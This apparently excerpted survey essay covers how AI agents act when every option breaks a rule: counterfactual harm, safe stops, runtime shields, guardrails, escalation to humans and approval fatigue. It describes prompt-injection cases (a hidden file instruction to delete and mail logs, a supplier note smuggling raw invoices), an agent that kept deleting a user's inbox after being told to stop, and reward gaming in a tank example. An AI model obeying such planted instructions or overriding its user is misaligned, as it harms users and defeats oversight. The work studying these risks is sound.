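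The cause of a dilemma doesn't change how much harm each option does. If option B is best for the tank, it is best whether the agent overheated the tank or took over from someone who had. But it may matter who suffers the harm. Suppose a speeding driver can either hit a wall and break their own leg or hit a pedestrian and break the pedestrian's leg. The total injury is the same, but the driver created the danger and so seems to have the stronger duty to bear the injury.

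Jeff McMahan defended a more demanding view in 2005. He imagines a conscientious driver who maintains the car well and drives carefully, but a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian. McMahan argues that even this driver is liable to bear the harm, because they chose to do something that carries a small risk to others. Critics find this too harsh on someone who did nothing wrong. If McMahan is right, self-driving cars should often put the risk on their passengers, who chose the trip, instead of on pedestrians.

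### What counts as harming someone

On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, measure this as

harm = the expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where U_actual is how well things go after the action and U_default is how well they would have gone after some default action in the same circumstances. Gains don't cancel out losses.

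In their example, half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent but kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment 80 per cent survive, so an agent that considers only survival rates has no preference. But half of those killed by the reaction would have lived without treatment, so the second treatment harms 10 per cent of patients, while the first harms nobody.

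Counting counterfactual harm as well as deaths can change the choice in a crash. Suppose a car will hit two pedestrians at 72 kilometres per hour unless it swerves and hits a third at the same speed. If each person hit has a 40 per cent risk of death, going straight causes 0.8 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.4. If going straight is the default, it does no counterfactual harm, while swerving does 0.4. An agent that adds this harm, weighted by λ, to the expected deaths should swerve if 0.4 + 0.4λ is less than 0.8, or λ is below 1. The weight expresses how much worse it is to endanger somebody who was safe than to let an existing danger continue.

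Whether an option counts as harmful depends heavily on the default it is compared with, so an agent that can choose its own default can make almost any action look harmless. If the default is doing nothing, and doing nothing would burst the tank, none of the three options does harm by comparison. If the default is what the operators would normally have done, and they would have drained the tank safely, all three may do harm.

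Critics also object that the counterfactual account misses some obvious harms. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a file that a faulty program would have deleted a minute later. The owner is hardly worse off than they would have been, so the account implies that the agent did almost no harm. The account can also imply harm where most people see none. In *Doing Away with Harm*, Ben Bradley (2012) imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

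In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead ask whether the action actually caused an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing. By this test, the agent that deleted the file caused its loss, regardless of what would have happened to the file otherwise. Someone still has to set the default level, but it can reflect what the owner was entitled to expect, such as that the file would stay where they put it.

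Under the counterfactual account, when an agent is past recovery, much of the harm was done before the violation. In the six-state graph, failure became unavoidable when the agent moved from state 2 to state 3. A later move can make failure happen sooner, but it can't determine whether failure happens. Accounts of harm are therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible than for choosing between the remaining options. The main exception is an option that shifts the danger to somebody who was safe.

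### Does a rule for violating well invite violations?

An agent told how to break a rule in the mildest way may come to treat mild violations as acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides some evidence of this in people. When day-care centres in Israel introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The paper suggests that parents had started to see lateness as a service they could buy.

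The parents could choose to be late whenever they were willing to pay. An agent can follow a stricter procedure:

1. If any action keeps the state in the viability kernel, choose only among those actions.
2. If none does, choose the action that leads to the mildest violation.

With this procedure, a lenient ranking in step 2 can't lead the agent to leave the kernel, because the agent uses the ranking only when it is already outside. Without step 2, the agent would face the same penalty for every violation and would have no reason to limit the damage. The economist George Stigler pointed out a similar problem in 1970: a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand.

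The objection is stronger when nobody can say exactly where the kernel ends. An agent that finds step 2 more convenient may conclude too quickly that no viable action is left. If the designers assume worst-case behaviour from everyone else, step 2 would govern almost all ordinary driving. They would then need an explicit limit on the probability of a violation, since a penalty alone can't reliably enforce one.

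Designers can also penalise the agent for leaving the kernel, separately from what happens afterwards. Massiani and colleagues note that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. In the shelf example with the longest fall, moving the penalty from the floor to the edge reduces the amount needed from about 43,900 to about 2. Once the robot is falling, it has already received the penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect its choices on the way down. Designers who can't locate the kernel's edge can often still recognise a step that crosses it, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and penalise that step.

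## When stopping or doing nothing is safe, and when it is not

Whether an agent can safely stop depends on exactly what it stops doing and what happens without it. This holds even when the agent can't tell which of its other options does the least harm, and stopping may seem simpler.

Abstaining can mean withholding the next action, halting the process or giving up control. An agent that withholds its next action keeps running, so it can still watch, keep records and act later. Halting the process ends the program and everything it was doing continuously, such as turning a steering wheel or holding a list in memory. An agent that gives up control passes its access to a person or another system, and can no longer act even if it foresees a problem.

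Each kind of abstention leaves a different default action behind, and so has its own shelter, the set of states that stay acceptable under that action alone:

S = { x₀ ∈ K : the path from x₀ under the default action stays in K for all t ≥ 0 }

Doing nothing avoids every violation if and only if the state is in the shelter. If outside events can change the path, every path they could produce has to stay in K. Doing nothing is one of the agent's options, so the shelter always lies inside the ordinary kernel. An agent that stops in the kernel but outside the shelter causes a violation it could have avoided. Outside the kernel, every option is harmful, so the agent has to rank stopping along with the others.

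| | Withhold the next action | Halt the process | Give up control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parked on a level street | Stays parked | Stays parked | Stays parked until somebody drives it |
| Car on a bend | Keeps its last steering angle and leaves the road where the bend ends | The wheel straightens and the car leaves the road within a second | Stays on the road only if somebody is ready to steer |
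| Payroll run, 600 of 1,000 salaries sent | 400 people stay unpaid, but the agent still knows who they are | The list of payments is lost, and a restart pays 600 people twice | Somebody else can finish, if they get the list before the deadline |

The parked car is in the shelter in all three columns. It wouldn't be if it stood on a railway crossing with a train due, so being at rest is not enough to put a car in the shelter.

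Suppose the car on the bend is travelling at 20 metres per second, the bend has a radius of 100 metres, and the car has one metre of road to spare on the outside. If the wheel straightens, the car leaves the road after 14 metres, or 0.7 seconds. Even under full braking in a straight line, it reaches the edge at about 13 metres per second, because it needs 25 metres to stop. To stop on the road, it has to steer and brake together. Following the bend takes 20²/100 = 4 metres per second squared of the 8 that the tyres can supply. That leaves √(8² − 4²) ≈ 6.9 for braking, and more as the car slows. The car then stops safely after about 26 metres, but only if its controller keeps working for another two and a half seconds.

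Whether the payroll agent can safely stop depends on the requirements. If the only rule is that nobody receives a wrong payment, withholding the next payment is safe at any point. If everybody also has to be paid by midnight, doing nothing is unsafe even before the run starts. Double payments are possible only after the agent has started and before it has saved its list. Some developers therefore ask their models to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway.

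### A certificate that depends on a safe stop

The safe-stop assumption is that halting is always possible and always leads to a safe state. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The paper treats a language model as a controller that nobody can analyse and puts a shield between it and its tools. The shield lists the permitted actions for each state, always including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human. The resulting certificate relies on the safe-stop assumption and gives an upper bound on the chance of irreversible harm during a task, whichever model is behind the shield.

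They describe the state by a few true-or-false facts, called predicates, such as whether the agent may write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has already made an irreversible call. They assume that these facts and the next action are enough to determine the chances of each next state, so that the rest of the conversation adds nothing. The worst chance of harm within j steps is then

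Vⱼ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT.

The probabilities P have to come from logs of earlier tasks. For each pair of state and action, Baheri and Wei use a number of observations n that they choose before looking at the data, because how often an agent visits a state may depend on how things went earlier. They then allow for every set of probabilities within a distance

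β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ) )

of the estimate, where m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Robust value iteration repeats the calculation of V with the most harmful probabilities that this distance allows. For example, with 4,000 observations, two possible results, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. The calculation can shift half of that from the harmless result to the harmful one, so it treats an estimated risk of 1 per cent as about 4.2 per cent. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, it assumes the worst result that the action could have.

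Baheri and Wei tested the shield on a simulated file system, where the agent had to make an authorised change after getting confirmation. They built the shield from logs of 4,000 tasks run by a scripted agent that had never done any harm. They then ran 150 tasks with each of seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small language models at two settings each. In 39 of the 150 tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the controllers ended between 0 and 84.7 per cent of their tasks in an unsafe state. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks ended in one. A method that took the scripted agent's logs at face value certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller could do harm every time, because the dangerous actions had never appeared in those logs.

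When the shield blocked an action, it asked the language model to choose again, and it halted only after blocking four choices in a row. Allowing these retries made a large difference. One mid-sized model had kept trying to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model went back and got the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. Halting at the first blocked call would have prevented this. At one of its settings, the smallest model began every task with a forbidden call and every task ended in a halt, so it had a perfect safety record but completed no tasks.

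The proof assumes that HALT is certain to lead from any state that isn't already unsafe to a safe state that the system never leaves. Because HALT has only one possible result, the method sets its β to zero, and no amount of logged data could count against HALT. The assumption also guarantees that a certificate exists, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, and the procedure for building a shield, which removes dangerous actions one at a time, can always fall back on that shield.

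Suppose instead that halting from the starting state does harm one time in ten. Every shield has to permit HALT, so the worst permitted controller can choose it at once. No certificate can then guarantee a risk below 10 per cent, and no shield will qualify if the designer accepts only a 5 per cent risk. The assumption that halting is safe is reasonable in the simulated file system, because a state counts as unsafe only if the agent has made a destructive call, and halting makes no calls. For the payroll agent, a certificate could cover wrong payments but not missed ones, unless the designers added the deadline to the unsafe states and gave up the guarantee about HALT.

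Marín and Chaudhary take a similar approach in RiskGate, their system for supervising AI agents. RiskGate tightens the agent's limits to keep its behaviour within a set V of acceptable states, and it can always issue a STOP command. They prove that the viability kernel is never empty for a larger set, which contains V and every state in which RiskGate has issued STOP. Their strategy leaves the limits alone until the agent reaches the edge of V, then stops it. This can't fail, because every state after STOP counts as acceptable by definition.

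Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak". They don't model what happens after STOP, and leave recovery to people. Staying inside V without STOP would require RiskGate to tighten its limits faster than the agent's behaviour drifts, and they have not yet tested whether it does. They report no quantitative evaluation of the system.

### Recovering instead of refusing

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal is often the wrong response for an agent already in danger. A typical language model guardrail blocks outputs it flags as unsafe. If the output is the next steering command for a fast car, blocking it can cause a crash.

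Their guardrail, ReGuard, also chooses a replacement. It is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation z and scores a proposed action a by

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) }.

Here ℓ(s′) is the distance from failure in the next state, and V(z′) is the safety value from the previous section, the largest margin the agent can keep from then on. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard on what happened in a simulator after each action, rather than on human labels for unsafe text.

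In the driving test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead at each step. The researchers first let each system drive throughout.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar guardrail, given exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
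| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task and date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. The comparison with flag-and-block is more informative. When the researchers used each guardrail to protect other language models that were driving, the blocking guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but it reached the goal no more often than the models did alone. Its failure rate was low because the simulator ended the run whenever the guardrail intervened to stop the car. This in effect built the safe-stop assumption into the test, although a real car would have kept moving.

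Giving the blocking guardrail a good recovery policy helped little. The guardrail had learned to recognise only actions that lead straight to a crash, so by the time it raised an alarm, it was often too late for the car to recover. ReGuard did better because its monitor and fallback had learned together, and the monitor stepped in while the fallback could still work.

In the shopping test, an agent started with a basket that cost more than the user's $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout, so doing nothing meant overspending. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget from seven of eight starting baskets, and the model ReGuard was built on did so from five. A difference of two baskets is weak evidence that ReGuard's training helped.

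Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a simulated driver. When an adviser stays silent, the default action is whatever the person would do alone. The simulated driver failed in 54.7 per cent of runs alone and 25.4 per cent with ReGuard's advice. However, the researchers had told ReGuard which way to steer and tested only how well it put the advice into words.

ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It detected only 56 per cent of the proposed actions after which its fallback would fail to keep the car safe.

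### Holding still or backing away

Withholding an action can be safe but still a poor choice. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that carries metal objects past charged batteries. An object that comes close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. A filter rejected movements that would bring the object too close, and the researchers compared four things the arm could do next: hold still, retreat from the terminals, or make either of two minimal corrections, which change the rejected movement as little as possible. The results below come from one version of the filter, with 192 runs for each row.

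| After a rejected movement | Completed the task | Came within 20 mm of both terminals |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Minimal correction, continuous | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Minimal correction, from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% |

Holding still cut the task success rate by two thirds compared with retreating, without making the arm safer. The filter rejected about a fifth of all movements when the arm held still, against 2 per cent with retreat, presumably because an arm that stays put keeps repeating the same movement. Minimal corrections kept the arm working but left it near the edge of the forbidden zone, where it repeatedly came too close. Retreat also gave the best balance when the batteries were in a different place each time.

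The retreating arm had exact information about where the terminals were and how big the object was. When Cao and colleagues introduced a typical error of 10 mm in the filter's estimate of the object's size, the share of runs that came too close rose from 1.6 to 12.0 per cent with one version of the filter. Underestimating the object's size makes every clearance look larger than it is, so an arm can back away and still be too close.

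### The Cruise collision

A retreat can also be the most harmful option when the agent's model of the situation is wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigators' reports that Cruise had commissioned.

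| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends its braking command |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
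| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling over according to the type of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact, so it pulled over. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and recalled all 950 copies of the software. Cruise said the taxi would have stayed where it was with the updated version. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, calls the accident the most severe in the company's history.

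The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over often makes sense, since a car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for blocking streets and interfering with emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

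But the taxi had just hit something it couldn't identify. If dragging a person is ten thousand times worse than blocking a lane for a minute, pulling over at once is better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in ten thousand. The remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect, but the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second. Koopman concludes that waiting briefly for them would have been justified, and that a car should locate everyone near it, including anyone underneath, before it moves again.

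### Side-effect penalties that use inaction as a baseline

Some methods for training cautious agents build the safe-stop assumption into the reward. The designer subtracts a penalty for side effects, measured by how far the outcome differs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = λ × distance(outcome after acting, outcome after inaction),

where λ sets how much side effects count. In the shelter this works fairly well, because inaction leaves things acceptable and a small difference from it is usually harmless.

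Suppose a chemical tank will burst within a minute unless the agent opens a valve. The designer gives 80 points for saving the tank, sets λ at 1, and scores the difference between an intact tank and a burst one as 100. Opening the valve earns 80 − 100 = −20 points and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent lets the tank burst. The agent would also incur no penalty for wrecking the tank with a careless command, because the tank would have burst anyway. The counterfactual account of harm had the same problem in the case of the file that a faulty program was about to delete.

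Raising the reward to 120 points makes the rescue worthwhile. But if the agent gets the points as soon as it opens the valve and incurs the penalty at the end, it can collect the 120 points and then burst the tank itself. The result is the same as if it had done nothing, so it avoids the 100-point penalty.

Designers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the present moment on, instead of doing nothing from the start of the task. Bursting the tank after it has been made safe then counts as a new side effect. But for the car on the bend, doing nothing now means leaving the road, so this comparison counts steering correctly as a large side effect and driving into the ditch as none.

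A better baseline would be the outcome of a fallback that the designers know is safe. They could also penalise only changes for the worse. Either way, somebody has to decide which outcomes are worse than others, and much of the appeal of using inaction as the baseline was that it avoided that decision.

### Reasons to stop anyway

Stopping is still simpler and more predictable than a cleverer fallback. OpenAI's central halt can block a job's next request without any information about what the job is doing, whereas ReGuard needed a simulator of the task and a separate definition of failure. Predictability also helps rescuers, who can plan around a car only if they know it will stay still. When firefighters reached the Cruise taxi, they asked the remote staff to keep it stationary while they freed the pedestrian.

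A stop command is also hard to misuse. An attacker who persuades an agent that its database is under threat might get it to copy the data to the attacker's server for safekeeping. If the agent's only emergency response is to stop, the same lie only interrupts its work. Marín and Chaudhary apply this idea to RiskGate's limits, which the software can tighten but never loosen, so false readings can't cause it to give the agent more freedom. The drawback is that an attacker may be able to halt the agent at any time, and a person has to undo any tightening that goes too far.

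The strongest reason to stop, where stopping is known to be safe, is that an agent that has just received a correction should trust its own model less. ReGuard approved 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback could keep the car safe, and 44 per cent of those from which it couldn't. At those rates, if one in ten proposed actions is beyond recovery, about 5 per cent of the approved actions are too. If half of the proposed actions are beyond recovery, 31 per cent of the approved ones are. Corrections tend to arrive when something has already gone wrong, so an agent that has just received one is more likely to be in a situation where many of its options are beyond recovery, and its confidence that it can recover is less reliable than usual.

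Designers can also make stopping safe in more situations. If the payroll program saves a record of each payment before sending the next, halting it leaves at most one payment unrecorded, and a person can check that payment with the bank. Train brakes clamp on when the air pressure fails, so a train with a broken brake pipe stops by itself. Even so, on some lines with long tunnels, drivers can override a passenger's emergency brake, because a burning train is safer outside the tunnel than stopped inside it.

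## Handing the decision to a human in time

An agent that has no safe action left and can't safely stop may still be able to escalate, which means passing the decision to a human or another authority. Whoever receives it may have actions that the agent lacks, as when an administrator can attach a new disk to a full server. They may have better information, such as whether anybody still needs an archive. Or they may have the authority, which the agent lacks, to decide who is harmed when every option hurts somebody.

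If a person can't do more than the agent, has no extra information and would make the same choice, asking them only uses up time. For example, a driver 16 metres from a wall gains nothing by consulting a passenger who can't brake any harder, sees the same road and would also prefer the slower crash.

An agent can ask a person before it acts, ask while it is acting, or report afterwards. If nothing gets worse in the meantime, asking beforehand does no harm beyond delaying the task. If the agent asks while acting, the situation keeps changing as the person reads the question. Reporting afterwards lets people start repairs and take over any remaining decisions, though it can't change what the agent did. It suits cases like the stolen password, where the agent should block the account at once.

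Asking beforehand protects people only if the agent can't go ahead without an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A program between the agent and its tools can hold each action until somebody approves it, so the protection doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

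### When waiting pays

Suppose the agent's own best fallback causes a harm of 10 if the agent uses it now. If the agent waits and help arrives in time, the harm is only 2, but if help arrives too late, the harm is 40. Let p be the chance that help arrives in time. The expected harm from waiting is

2p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 38p,

which is less than 10 only if p > 30/38, or about 0.79. With even odds of timely help, waiting causes an expected harm of 21, more than twice as much as acting at once.

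Waiting often does harm of its own. If a harm of w builds up during the wait, the condition becomes

p > (30 + w)/38.

Waiting is worthwhile at w = 4 only if the chance of timely help exceeds 0.89, and at w = 8 or more it is not worthwhile even if help is certain to arrive in time.

Help is in time if it takes effect by the last useful moment, so p depends on the time left as well as on the person. Suppose an on-call engineer resolves 60 per cent of problems within 5 minutes and 85 per cent within 15. If no harm builds up while it waits, an agent with 15 minutes left should wait for the engineer, and one with 5 minutes left should act.

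These thresholds assume that an agent which waits loses its fallback. If the fallback will work just as well later, the agent can wait until the last moment and then use it. The worst outcome is then 10 instead of 40, plus whatever harm builds up, so waiting pays if

2p + 10(1 − p) + w < 10, or p > w/8.

With w = 1, a chance of help above one in eight is enough, so keeping the fallback available can matter more than finding a faster human.

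### A holding policy

While it waits, the agent needs a holding policy, a way of acting that keeps the state where help can still work. Let Viab_H(K) be the viability kernel worked out with the human's actions as well as the agent's. It can include states outside the agent's own kernel, and these are the states in which escalation can do the most good. The target is

C = { states in Viab_H(K) with the human in control },

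and the agent has to be in the capture basin of C, meaning that it can reach C without leaving K on the way. Since the agent doesn't choose when the human arrives, a single policy has to work for every plausible arrival time. In practice, it has to keep the state inside Viab_H(K) until the latest of them.

Suppose the website's disk has 60 gigabytes free and fills at 2 gigabytes a minute, and the agent has no permission to delete anything. An administrator can attach a second disk in 5 minutes, during which the first takes in another 10 gigabytes, so the administrator has to start within 25 minutes. If the agent switches off detailed logging, the disk fills at 1 gigabyte a minute and the administrator has 55 minutes to start. If the administrator may take 40 minutes to respond, the agent has to switch off detailed logging to guarantee that the second disk is attached in time.

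Sometimes even the human can't keep the state in K. The holding policy should then keep the milder violations available until the human has chosen one. Formally, the agent can replace K with a larger set that excludes only the worst outcomes. For the overheating tank, this larger set might include any temperature less than 20 degrees over the limit.

### Learning when to ask

The calculations above assume that the agent knows how harmful each outcome would be. An inexperienced agent may not know this, and it can't safely find out by trial and error if some mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often such an agent has to ask a mentor for help.

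In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who immediately shows what they would do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The chance of getting through every round is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is

regret = ∏ μ(mentor's action) − ∏ μ(agent's action).

The goal is for the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks also approaches zero. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

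The main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent in situation x takes the action the mentor would choose in x′, rather than the one the mentor would choose in x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can face an environment where catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would always avoid it. Their construction splits the range of situations into many small sections, and an answer in one section doesn't help the agent choose the right action in another. For example, take a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and suppose the agent's questions cover only a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and it guesses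 wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if it were safe to make mistakes. The agent follows an ordinary learning method, but asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar situation. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

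If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then over T rounds the guaranteed regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with n = 1 give a regret of 0.01, and the agent asks in 10 per cent of rounds. With n = 10, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks in 72 per cent of rounds. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use in a complicated environment.

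*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Some earlier measures compared the agent only with the best it could still do, so an agent that had entered a state where every action earns almost nothing would count as a success from then on. The new result still requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly and to have a mentor available.

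Neither result is much help to an agent that can no longer recover. In the 2024 model, rounds after a catastrophe don't count, and if catastrophe is almost certain even for the mentor, regret is close to zero whatever the agent does. The 2025 model can give some bad states higher rewards than others, but its guarantee covers average performance from the start, not an agent that has already gone wrong. In both models the mentor answers before the agent acts, so the correction delay is zero and the agent never needs a holding policy.

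### How long drivers need to take over

Self-driving cars provide the best measurements of how long a handover takes. UN Regulation 157, an international vehicle rule issued by the UN commission UNECE, requires a holding policy for cars that drive themselves on motorway-like roads while the driver does something else. Since January 2023, it has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour.

When such a car needs its driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It has to intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins, unless there has been a severe failure. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop even if the driver never responds.

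A car at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in those 10 seconds. The regulation generally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs another 50 metres to stop. It therefore has to issue the demand 250 metres ahead, compared with the 45 metres a driver needs with a one-second delay and full braking. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car has to issue the demand about 524 metres ahead.

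Ten seconds is ample time to take hold of the wheel. In a simulator study of 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62. The main attraction of an automated car is that the driver can do something else, but *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that drivers who have been doing so generally need longer to take over.

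Drivers need more warning to drive well after a takeover than to take control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds. A fast reaction may just mean that the driver had no time to look around. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes takeover time as only the minimum that a sufficient time budget has to cover.

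### How well people judge an agent's requests

People who supervise software agents often have more time than drivers, but they may not see what makes a request dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

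They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and varied how much the prompt contained.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
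| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Organising it by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a decrease of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8.

A timely answer helps only if it is right, so these error rates matter for the waiting threshold. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a late one, p is the chance that the answer is both timely and right. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers rejected only 75.8 per cent of unsafe requests. An agent that needs p above 0.79 should therefore use its own fallback instead of asking these reviewers, even if they answer instantly. Experts reviewing their own systems might do better than unpaid volunteers in a simulation.

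Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these. That may understate their judgement, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. They blocked about 68 per cent of the other six.

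Another group in the study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about under those rules. After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than the people who reviewed each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and the person may have less time and attention when the agent asks.

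Experienced users often stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. A person who interrupts is usually correcting an action already under way, but an agent that asks can choose a moment when it is safe to wait.

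### Handovers at the worst moment

Agents may ask for help too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests on real cars in which two vehicles warned the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane. The paper puts the average driver's reaction time at about 2.7 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 54 metres in that time.

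A designer can avoid late handovers by making the agent ask earlier or keep control. Under Regulation 157, the car has to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, and it may delay handing over until the danger has passed. During an ordinary transition, it gives up control only when the driver overrides it or is holding the wheel and paying attention. The same rule suits a software agent, which should keep its holding policy running until a person confirms that they have taken over. If the agent asks earlier, though, more of its requests will turn out to be unnecessary.

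### Alarm fatigue

People who get too many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

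*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

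Designers can reduce fatigue by having agents ask less often. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends the strictest monitoring where the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse and the agent has wide powers. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer approach, and the system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

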